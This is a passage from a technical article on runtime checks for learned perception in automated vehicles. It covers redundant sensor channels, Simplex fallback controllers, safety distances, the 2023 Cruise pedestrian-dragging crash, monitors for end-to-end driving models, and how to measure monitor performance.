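P(both channels fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel contains any fault)

If the simple program has no faults, it never fails, so the two channels cannot fail together. If it has a fault, the bound assumes the worst case, in which it fails every time the learned channel does. The bound therefore does not depend on the correlation between their failures. If the learned channel misses one object in 1,000 and engineers estimate a 1 per cent chance that the simple program has a fault, both channels fail in at most 10 cases in a million. Two learned channels with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.1 between their failures would fail together in about 101 cases in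 a million.

The 1 per cent is a judgement about the program based on reviews and proofs, and test drives cannot measure it. The bound also assumes that finding a fault in the simple program would not change the estimated miss rate of the complex channel, which seems reasonable if different people built the two from different specifications.

A larger difficulty in perception is that a perfect program can still receive useless data. If the lidar gets no echo from a dark car or through dense fog, even a correct program will report no obstacle. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of the cases that the learned channel misses. The bound then becomes 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.05), or 60 cases in a million, and five sixths of it comes from the sensor. Further proofs about the code would then help little compared with a different sensor or a rule that treats missing echoes as unknown space.

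A simple channel also raises false alarms. A program that brakes for any group of points will brake for steam and for spray from a lorry, because telling these from solid objects is the kind of task that developers give to a trained model. Designers can limit false alarms by letting the simple channel act only within the car's stopping distance and leaving everything further away to the learned one. The channel is harder to keep simple in a camera-only car, because its software has to infer distance from an image.

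## What the controller does with a doubtful output

When a check casts doubt on an output, the car still has to respond, and its options range from keeping a little more distance to stopping. Each response is safe only in some conditions and for a limited time.

| Response | Safe when | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Use the output with a wider margin | The module reports the object, and its error has a known bound | As long as the bound holds |
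| Hold the last good value | The object cannot have changed its motion much | A few tenths of a second in fast traffic |
| Limit the output's authority | Doing too little for a moment is harmless | Until a real obstacle would need full braking |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can still recover from the present state | As long as its own sensors work |
| Slow down | The car can stop within the distance it can check, and traffic behind can react | As long as the view gets no worse |
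| Stop | The place is safe to stand in, and nobody is under the car | Minutes in a quiet street, less on a motorway |

### Safety distances that grow with uncertainty

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = v × ρ + a × ρ² ÷ 2 + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The following car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at B or less. The first three terms add up to the following car's stopping distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 39 metres.

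The formula treats the measurements as exact. A planner can allow for perception errors by using a pessimistic value for each measurement. Suppose the reported gap has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the reported speed of the car ahead has one of 1 metre per second, and the planner allows for three standard deviations of each. It then assumes that the car ahead is travelling at only 27 metres per second, which raises the minimum distance to 50 metres. It also subtracts 6 metres from the reported gap, which must therefore be at least 56 metres. Most of the extra 17 metres comes from the uncertainty in speed. Each additional 0.1 seconds of confirmation time lengthens the response time and adds about 4 metres to the required gap.

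Confidence scores are a poor basis for safety margins. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, used a walking robot's camera to steer both that robot and a small robot car without a camera. Their software adds a safety margin around every obstacle. A margin based on confidence alone would have been smallest for the closest and most safety-critical class of object, because that class had the highest scores. They therefore added the error from converting an image position to a position on the ground. They treat a detection without a score as having the maximum uncertainty.

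Giving the controller the size of the uncertainty can also reduce unnecessary caution. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) compares driving agents trained on deliberately inaccurate perception, with and without this information. Agents that received it drove faster in all but one type of situation, perhaps because the other agents had to be cautious all the time.

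No margin protects against a miss.

### Acting on the worst state that fits the output

A planner can also work backwards from an output to all the situations that might have produced it, and act on the most dangerous one. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead:

1. They drove a simulated car for three hours in 20 weather settings and recorded about 5,000 pairs of perception output and true state.
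2. They trained a Bayesian neural network on these pairs. Its weights are random, so repeated runs on the same output give different estimates of the true state, which together form a set of possible states.
3. While driving, the software picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the shortest gap or the largest distance from the middle of the lane.
4. The original controller then acts on that state as if it were the truth.

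The researchers combined three roads, six weather settings and three steering methods into 54 simulated scenarios. With the true positions as input, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned modules alone, it hit the car ahead or left its lane in exactly the 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

The method's guarantee assumes that the true state always lies within the predicted set, a condition called conformance. In the other 12 scenarios, the true state did not always lie within the set. Suppose the set contains gaps between 20 and 26 metres and the true gap is 16. The controller then treats 20 metres as the riskiest case, and the car brakes too late. On test data from new scenarios, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues concede that any method that learns the set from data has this problem.

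Their detailed results suggest that the steering method also mattered:

| Steering method | Unsafe with the learned modules alone | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (aims at a point further along the path) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (corrects heading and sideways offset) | 15 | 12 |
| Simple geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

All three methods faced the same roads and weather, so a true state outside the set probably causes a crash only when the controller is also sensitive to the error.

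In the scenarios the correction made safe, the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception. All of these results come from a simulator, and real fog may push the true state outside the set more often.

### How quickly a held value goes out of date

If the detector loses an object, the tracker can keep it in the object list and move it along at its last known speed. If the object is a car that starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just after the last detection, the list goes wrong quickly:

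| Time since last detection | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.25 m | 2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 4 m/s |
| 1 s | 4 m | 8 m/s |
| 2 s | 16 m | 16 m/s |

Buerkle and colleagues give critical error sizes of 3 metres per second for speed and 1 metre for position. The speed error reaches its critical size after 0.4 seconds and the position error after 0.5 seconds.

The safety margin shrinks by more than the position error. Suppose both cars were travelling at 30 metres per second. After 1 second, the car ahead is 4 metres closer than the list shows and has slowed to 22 metres per second. By the formula above, the slower speed adds 26 metres to the minimum distance. The total loss is 30 metres, which is the distance the following car covers in that second. A planner can therefore limit the hold to the spare distance divided by the car's own speed. With 10 metres to spare at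 30 metres per second, the limit is a third of a second.

Holding a value also leaves less time to brake. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car, and the tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. If the fallback starts only when the tracker drops the object, nearly two thirds of the available frames are already gone.

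Commands also go out of date, so Dwedar and colleagues give each one an expiry time, which has to be longer than the total delay from camera to robot. If a command fails this or any other check, the robot holds its position or stops.

### Limits on authority

A controller can act on a doubtful output if it limits the effect. Boeing's revised MCAS, for example, can never command more than the pilots can override. The limit has to cover the total effect, such as the speed a car may lose because of one unconfirmed detection, and not just each command. The original MCAS limited each command but issued it repeatedly.

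A car may slow down in response to a doubtful detection, but it should not speed up in response to a doubtful report of a clear road, as with the asymmetric rules for combining sensors. Weak braking is safe only while the car still has room to brake hard later. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, a car needs 225 metres to stop from 30 metres per second.

### A complex driver and a simple checker

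If the main controller's inputs are too doubtful to use, a simpler controller can take over. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, also called the doer/checker pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally drives. Nobody has shown that it is safe.
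- The safe controller is simple enough to analyse and does something basic, such as halting.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in command. It can also switch if the network's answer arrives too late.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such a loop in addition to testing and verification, because neither can cover every situation a system will meet.

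The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose the safe controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second it needs 33 metres to stop, so the monitor can leave the network in control until an obstacle is 33 metres away. If it brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor must switch at 71 metres. A weak fallback therefore interrupts the network more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculating, while it drives, the states from which each can recover. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

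If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the danger has passed, the network may repeat its error, and rapid switching between controllers can make the system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking over. In the example, the monitor could take over at 33 metres and return control only beyond 50.

The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If it takes that distance from the network's own object list, it will miss any obstacle the network misses. An earlier design called Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own non-learned lidar detector, a simple verified channel of the kind described in the previous section. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least k × x + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the detection program. With invented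 values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector always finds an obstacle 0.7 metres high within 50 metres. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 23 metres per second, so that is its highest safe speed.

The checker's only response is to stop, and it cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let it use the lane lines that the learned driver detects. For an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, it then only takes its foot off the accelerator, so to speak, by cutting the throttle. They made the learned driver ignore a parked obstacle in a simulator and ran each version ten times:

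| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a checker that only stops | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a checker that also uses lane lines | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The stop-only checker prevented every collision but also ended nine of ten harmless trips. In a separate simulation, the checker passed the obstacle's position to a conventional planner, which steered around it and finished 29 of 39 runs.

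The safety proof assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car, that the sensors work and that the lane lines are right. It also requires that any learned output the checker uses neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Outputs that meet this condition can still fail from a common cause. In the experiment, one network produced both the lane lines and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so glare could corrupt both. The checker might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues accept that their version protects less well than the stop-only checker if both outputs fail together.

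### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down gives the other checks more time. If a detector first finds an obstacle at 50 metres, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared has 0.4 seconds for checks when travelling at 24 metres per second, and 2.3 seconds at 15. The car can keep driving at the lower speed for as long as the detector can still find obstacles at 50 metres.

The robotaxi company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, built a complete ladder of such responses into its cars. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains a technical analysis with the five "degraded states":

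| State | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Finish the day's driving, then get a repair |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits and return to the depot |
| 3 | Malfunction that degrades driving | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow to a stop on the backup system, away from junctions |
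| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The car enters these states when it diagnoses a fault in its own hardware or software. If all its parts work but its object list is wrong, it does not enter any of them.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the pedestrian signal and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its car behaved as it did, and the 2024 filing includes Exponent's report. The car had no relevant hardware or software fault and was not in a degraded state before the crash.

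| Time from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.3 s | The software classes her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The car begins to brake and steer because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (8.3 metres per second) |
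| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state and an order to stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

After a collision, the car's software either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending partly on where the impact had been. It inferred the impact location from the tracks of nearby objects just before the collision. The woman was lying so low and so close that the lidars used for this could detect only her raised leg, and her track did not match her true position. The software classified the collision as a side impact, and its rules for side impacts called for a move to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

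The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never tracked them. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. It stopped because the wheel sensors, which do not depend on perception, detected her body resisting the wheels.

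The fallback failed because it relied on the same tracks that had already gone wrong, at a time when a collision had made them least reliable. Unlike in Tempe, classification did not cause the second movement, since the rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

Exponent thinks an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking. It calculates that the car could have avoided her by braking at −0.78 seconds, the moment she landed. Koopman puts more weight on that finding and on the seconds before, when the car was tracking her and the Nissan on paths that met but its software did not consider that they might collide. He advises readers to assume that both the Exponent report and the law firm's report published with it present Cruise as favorably as possible.

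Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems. It says the defect could recur if a car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, and that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was.

The industry calls a stop of this kind a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every person nearby is clear, including anyone under the car, and that it is worth waiting briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. The design by Aslam and colleagues includes a remote control centre whose operators can stop a car, change its driving mode or steer it from a distance.

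### The cost of frequent fallback

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's decision to design its cars to get out of the way. In August 2023 a long line of Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district, and people also complained that the company's cars got in the way of emergency services. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

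Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. If a monitor needlessly stops each car once every 100 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day makes 150 needless stops a day. If each stop blocks a lane for ten minutes, that adds up to 25 hours of lane blockage a day. Many of the stops may also happen at the same time, because a fog bank or a faulty update affects many cars at once.

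On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane creates the same hazard as the stationary vehicles in the BlueCruise crashes. Pulling on to the hard shoulder is safer, but the car needs working perception to get there. A backup with its own sensor, covering only the shoulder and the lane beside it, would be enough for that manoeuvre.

Some machines cannot stop safely. Nesti and colleagues tested their architecture on a wheeled rover, which can halt, and on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. The pendulum's safe controller therefore has to keep it balanced. An aircraft in flight cannot stop either. The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 disabled the protection function that was acting on readings from frozen vanes and flew on without it. Their fallback was less automation and more work for the pilots, so an aircraft without pilots cannot use it.

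When the vision system's estimate of the runway's position is doubtful, the controller can make the aircraft climb away and try again, as long as there is enough fuel and the doubt arises early enough. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft 1 kilometre from the runway will reach it in about 14 seconds. If haze caused the doubt, the second approach may fail for the same reason, so the aircraft needs another way to find the runway or a clear airport within range.

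## Checking driving models that output no object list

Most of the checks described so far need an object list. Some newer cars use end-to-end models, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a driving decision and may never produce a list.

### From images to a path

The first layers of an end-to-end model turn recent camera images into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the scene. Later layers turn the embedding into the car's next move, which in some models is a pair of control commands. In a 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy put the input at roughly two billion tokens (small pieces of data) for 30 seconds of driving, and the output at two tokens, for steering and acceleration. Many research models instead output a path, a series of positions for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller follows.

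Developers usually train a driving model that outputs no object list to imitate recorded human driving, so nobody has to label objects. Without a list, a monitor has no speeds, sizes or classes to test, and a gate has nothing to compare. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, the only sign is a planned path that does not slow the car, and the same path would be correct on an empty road.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes models that skip perception from models that learn it as an auxiliary task, an extra output that helps with training. The second kind can still output objects, but the path it plans doesn't have to depend on them.

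A driving model can score well even when its planned path does not depend on the scene. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an experiment on a common benchmark, which scores planned paths by comparing them with recorded ones. Removing the perception input left the scores almost unchanged, because the car's own motion largely determines them.

### Errors at the boundaries between modules

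The case for end-to-end models is that an object list loses information. Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and says it is hard to pass uncertainty through it. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he gives the example of birds beside the road, whose leg movements show whether they are about to cross. An ordinary object list does not record those movements.

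Several failures described earlier fit this argument. In Tempe, the software lost the pedestrian's history when it reclassified her, and Waymo's software detected a pole but gave it too low a damage score. An end-to-end model has no such hand-written rules, but it can make other errors. Elluswamy concedes that a network with so much input can learn spurious correlations.

A model trained end to end can still output an object list. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange embeddings and are trained together, and which also outputs objects and road elements for checking. Learning to produce these outputs need not make driving worse. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), one planner scored 83.6 when it also learned to detect objects and 82.6 when it did not.

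### Checks on the planned path

The simplest check on a path asks whether the car can physically follow it. For a car with distance L between its axles, steering angle δ and speed v:

sideways acceleration = v² × tan δ ÷ L

At 15 metres per second, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase needs a lateral acceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared to follow a steering angle of 2 degrees. An angle of 8 degrees needs 11.3, which is more than the tyres can supply on a dry road. Checking for impossible steering angles catches only gross errors, because a path straight into a parked lorry is easy to follow and would pass.

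To catch a collision course, the monitor needs its own source of obstacles. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, built a monitor of this kind for three end-to-end planners:

1. A simple vehicle model calculates where the planned path will take the car over the next 3 seconds.
2. A separate camera network finds the surrounding road users, and the monitor extrapolates their motion. It enlarges their boxes to allow for errors in the forecast.
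3. If the boxes overlap, and the predicted collision is no later than the one predicted a frame earlier, the monitor records a hazard.
4. If enough recent checks record a hazard, a simple controller takes over. It returns control only after an unbroken run of safe checks.

The table shows results for UniAD, one of the planners, on 220 short simulated routes built around hazards.

| | UniAD alone | With the monitor | With the monitor and true obstacle positions |
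|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a violation | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| Collisions per kilometre | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Stop-signal violations per kilometre | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Across the three planners, the monitor took over before 94 per cent of violations, but 36 per cent of its takeovers were unnecessary. When it was given true obstacle positions, 31 per cent were still unnecessary, so most of the unnecessary takeovers came from the forecast and the takeover rule rather than from poor perception.

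The takeover rule acts as a confirmation time: a longer one reduces unnecessary takeovers but misses more violations. In a smaller test on ten routes, acting on a single hazard check caught every violation, but 70 per cent of takeovers were unnecessary. A setting based on the last ten checks cut that to 40 per cent but caught only half the violations. Each check took about 365 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent finding obstacles in the camera images. A car at 15 metres per second covers 5.5 metres in that time.

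The obstacle network relies on cameras, as the planner does, so it is less independent than the lidar channels described earlier.

A model that outputs only steering and acceleration gives no path to extrapolate. The checker can instead test whether the car would still have room to stop after following the command for one more step, as in the doer/checker pattern.

The system also needs a fallback for when every proposed path fails its check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes conservatively in that case and resumes normal driving only when a proposed path passes. The braking does not have to pass the check, so it is not guaranteed to be safe.

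### Checks on auxiliary outputs and internal values

If a planner also predicts where other road users will go, a monitor can check whether the planned path would hit them at their predicted positions. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this on four planners using the nuScenes recordings. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 metre of a real road user, and 7 to 8 per cent of plans did.

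In 45 to 61 per cent of these collisions, the planned path overlapped a road user in the planner's own predictions. A model can therefore produce a correct object list alongside an unsafe path.

The check cannot work for objects the planner never detected, which accounted for 11 to 21 per cent of the collisions. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict collisions from the planner's internal values. It ranked plans by risk about as well when the planner had missed the object as when it had detected it, so the internal values evidently contain information about some objects that never reach the list. At a fixed rate of false alarms, however, the network still caught fewer of the collisions with undetected objects than of the others.

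A second version also used the predicted positions of other road users. In simulated emergencies, where about half of the moments were dangerous, braking to a standstill whenever this version raised an alarm cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. On the ordinary recordings, a setting that gave one false alarm every two minutes detected only 34 to 54 per cent of the dangerous episodes. Detecting 71 to 84 per cent meant accepting a false alarm every 30 seconds, which is far too often for a monitor that stops the car.

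Developers can also remove auxiliary outputs after training, and a monitor can use only what the car computes while it drives. In *AlignDrive* (2026), extra predictions about the car's own motion help train the planner but take no part in driving. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can learn to reason about the positions of other vehicles during training, and that engineers can detach this output on the road.

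### Temporal logic over embeddings

Another approach writes rules about the embedding instead of about objects. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, have an engineer supply reference images of a situation to reach or avoid. A trained network converts these and the current image into embeddings, and the rule tests the distance between them:

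the situation holds if distance(current embedding, nearest reference embedding) ≤ ε

Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" combine these tests. In one example, a robot should not yet have grasped an object. The distances to the reference images over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With ε = 0.409, the rule "always not grasped" fails at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object.

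The threshold comes from recordings with known answers. One option is the value with the best F1 score, which balances missed events against false alarms. Another is to use conformal prediction to limit the share of missed events. In a simulated driving task with 100 recorded runs, conformal prediction raised the share of detected arrivals at a goal from 83 to 93 per cent but lowered the share of correct reports from 87 to 79 per cent.

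On recordings of real robot arms, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a vision-language model that answered questions about the images. The method found the correct order of steps in four of five recordings and failed in the one where different steps had similar embeddings.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that distance in an embedding need not match the distinctions a monitor needs, which is a serious problem in driving. The pedestrian 24 metres away in the first section's object list would cover about 71 by 25 pixels, or less than 0.1 per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, whereas dusk changes almost every pixel. A general-purpose network may therefore place an image of a junction with a pedestrian closer to an image of the junction without the pedestrian than to an image of the same pedestrian there at nightfall. The method also needs a reference image for each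 danger, so it cannot cover an obstacle nobody thought of. The experiments did not include road traffic.

### Safety margins under changing rules

Hoxha and colleagues' network, described earlier, estimates a safety margin directly from images, and engineers can change the safety rule without retraining it. The network predicts a fixed set of quantities, such as the smallest gap to the front over the last few steps, and a short program combines them. If a lane change requires space in front and to the left, the margin for the whole rule is the smaller of the front and left margins. One set of recordings is enough to calculate the error allowance for every rule built from the same quantities.

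The Waymo test is limited evidence about cars without an object list, for two reasons. The input images were small overhead views that the researchers rendered from the dataset, which a car's cameras do not supply. The statistical guarantee also applies to all moments taken together, and most of them are safe. For one safety-critical rule, 96 per cent of moments were safe, and the monitor certified 85 per cent of all moments as safe. Those certificates were right 98.5 per cent of the time, but the monitor still certified 32 per cent of the unsafe moments as safe.

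This does not break the guarantee, which allows the estimated margin to be too high 10 per cent of the time. Since only 4 per cent of moments were unsafe, a monitor could certify every unsafe moment as safe and still meet the guarantee. A monitor with a stricter guarantee, which must hold at every moment of a drive, certified no unsafe moments, but it certified only 52 per cent of all moments.

### Comparing the stated reason with the path

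A vision-language-action model takes in images and produces text and a path. The text names a manoeuvre and a reason for it, such as slowing down because the light is red. A monitor can compare the text with the path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model, using 150 pairs of text and path from simulated scenes based on real drives.

They first judged the text without looking at the path. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Text about keeping in lane was reliable 61 times out of 75, but text about changing lanes only 16 times out of 42. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. The table combines these judgements with a separate judgement of whether the path was safe.

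| Stated reason | Paths | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and matches the path | 74 | 2 |
| Reliable but does not match the path | 26 | 7 |
| Unreliable | 50 | 8 |

A mismatch is a useful warning, since 27 per cent of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with only 3 per cent of the matched ones. But a perfect comparison would catch only the seven unsafe paths in the second row. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, it can output text saying the road is clear and a path that continues ahead, and the two will match. In another set of 15 unsafe paths with reliable reasons, five matched their reason.

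Automating the comparison of text and path is difficult because the text refers to lanes and the path consists of coordinates. In one case the text called for a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved left. Yu and colleagues had a second model judge whether each text and path agreed. With coordinates alone, the F1 score for finding mismatches was between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the judging model. Adding positions relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map, raised it to between 0.65 and 0.82.

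The best version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. It also flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Yu and colleagues did not measure its speed. Alpamayo plans ten times a second. With the map data, only one judging model came close to that rate, at 0.102 seconds per check, and it had the lowest F1 score, 0.65. Two others took 3.75 and 30.5 seconds.

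The comparison also assumes that the text is related to how the model chose the path. According to research that Yu and colleagues cite, changing the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 changed its path, but the reasoning of another driving model, ORION, did not affect its actions.

### Deployed systems that keep an object channel

The companies' accounts differ on whether an object channel should remain. Elluswamy says Tesla's network no longer uses explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries to drive. Engineers can prompt it to output objects, traffic lights and occupied space for debugging, but only the control commands matter in the car.

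Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving models because their failures are hard to understand. In its design, a separate validation layer checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". But the validation layer also uses AI, and Waymo doesn't name a separate source of obstacle data for it in either of its accounts. If the layer relies on the main model's objects, a pedestrian missing from that model's output could be missing from the check too.

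Mobileye also opposes a single network. In *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving*, it lists transparency and controllability among the requirements for self-driving, and defines perception as "creating a factual description of reality".

NVIDIA sells a system with two complete stacks: an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo and a safety-certified perception and planning stack. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design, according to Kani's post on NVIDIA's blog, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the software also includes a "policy and safety evaluator", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

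NVIDIA does not explain in either account which of the two stacks prevails when they disagree. If the certified stack can always brake, it protects against an object the end-to-end model misses. But if the evaluator can overrule the certified stack, that protection depends on the evaluator, and the car again needs a rule for resolving disagreements, like the rules for camera, lidar and radar.

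## Testing whether the checks catch errors

A monitor can miss an error, raise a false alarm or react too late, so engineers have to test it as they would test the detector. The test results depend heavily on what they count.

### Four measures

Four numbers describe most of a monitor's performance:

- the share of dangerous errors it catches
- the number of false alarms per hour
- the time from the start of an error to the alarm
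- the time left to act after the alarm

Detection is measured as a share of errors and false alarms as a rate over time, because a monitor can only catch an error when one occurs but can raise a false alarm at any moment. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between failures per demand and failures per hour. It describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

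The two times determine whether catching an error helps. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its detector misses a pedestrian standing in the lane 50 metres ahead. The car needs 16 metres to stop with hard braking.

| Alarm after | Distance left | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 35 m | 1.3 s |
| 2 s | 20 m | 0.3 s |
| 2.5 s | 12.5 m | None |

A test that counts only whether the monitor raised an alarm would record three successes.

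Some collisions happen too quickly for any monitor to prevent. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which compares perception systems in simulated driving, therefore counts a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arose at least v ÷ 6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the speed in metres per second. This is the time needed to stop when decelerating at 6 metres per second squared, plus a short delay, or 2.9 seconds at 15 metres per second. Side and rear impacts do not count as preventable. Most collisions on its 155 routes were not preventable by braking. The experiment also counted missed braking episodes and needless hard braking, so a system could not score well by braking all the time.

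### Why accuracy per frame is the wrong measure

At ten frames a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames. If the detector makes one dangerous error in that hour and it lasts 3 seconds, a monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.9 per cent of frames correctly. A monitor that catches the error but raises a false alarm in 36 other frames also classifies 99.9 per cent correctly.

Counting errors instead of frames does not solve the problem if all errors count equally. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 errors in a test, of which 100 are dangerous:

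| | Errors | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 9,880 | 99.8% |
| Dangerous | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

This monitor catches 99 per cent of all errors but only one in five dangerous ones. A monitor that checks for sudden jumps could plausibly produce this result if most harmless errors are brief flickers and the dangerous ones are smooth or persistent.

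Standard detection scores have the same flaw. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Deciding which errors are dangerous is hard, though. Their method does not account for lanes, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated as critical in one dataset were outside the test car's path.

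The definition of failure can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors for a model that plans a path from camera images. One definition counted a planned heading as a failure if it differed from the human driver's. Such differences are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted these failures with a ranking score of 0.795, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor that scores 0.8 on this test may have learned only to recognise turns.

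### Safety gained and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to any monitor:

- safety gain = hazard without the monitor − hazard with it
- residual hazard = hazard with the monitor − hazard with perfect perception
- availability cost = performance without the monitor − performance with it

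Guerin and colleagues evaluate a safety monitor by its safety gain (the hazard it removes), its residual hazard (the hazard that remains), and its availability cost (the performance the system loses by using it). The first two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored module. To use these measures, engineers must first state how much hazard each kind of error creates, and Guerin and colleagues argue that most studies leave this assumption unstated. They also warn that a result holds only for the module and conditions tested.

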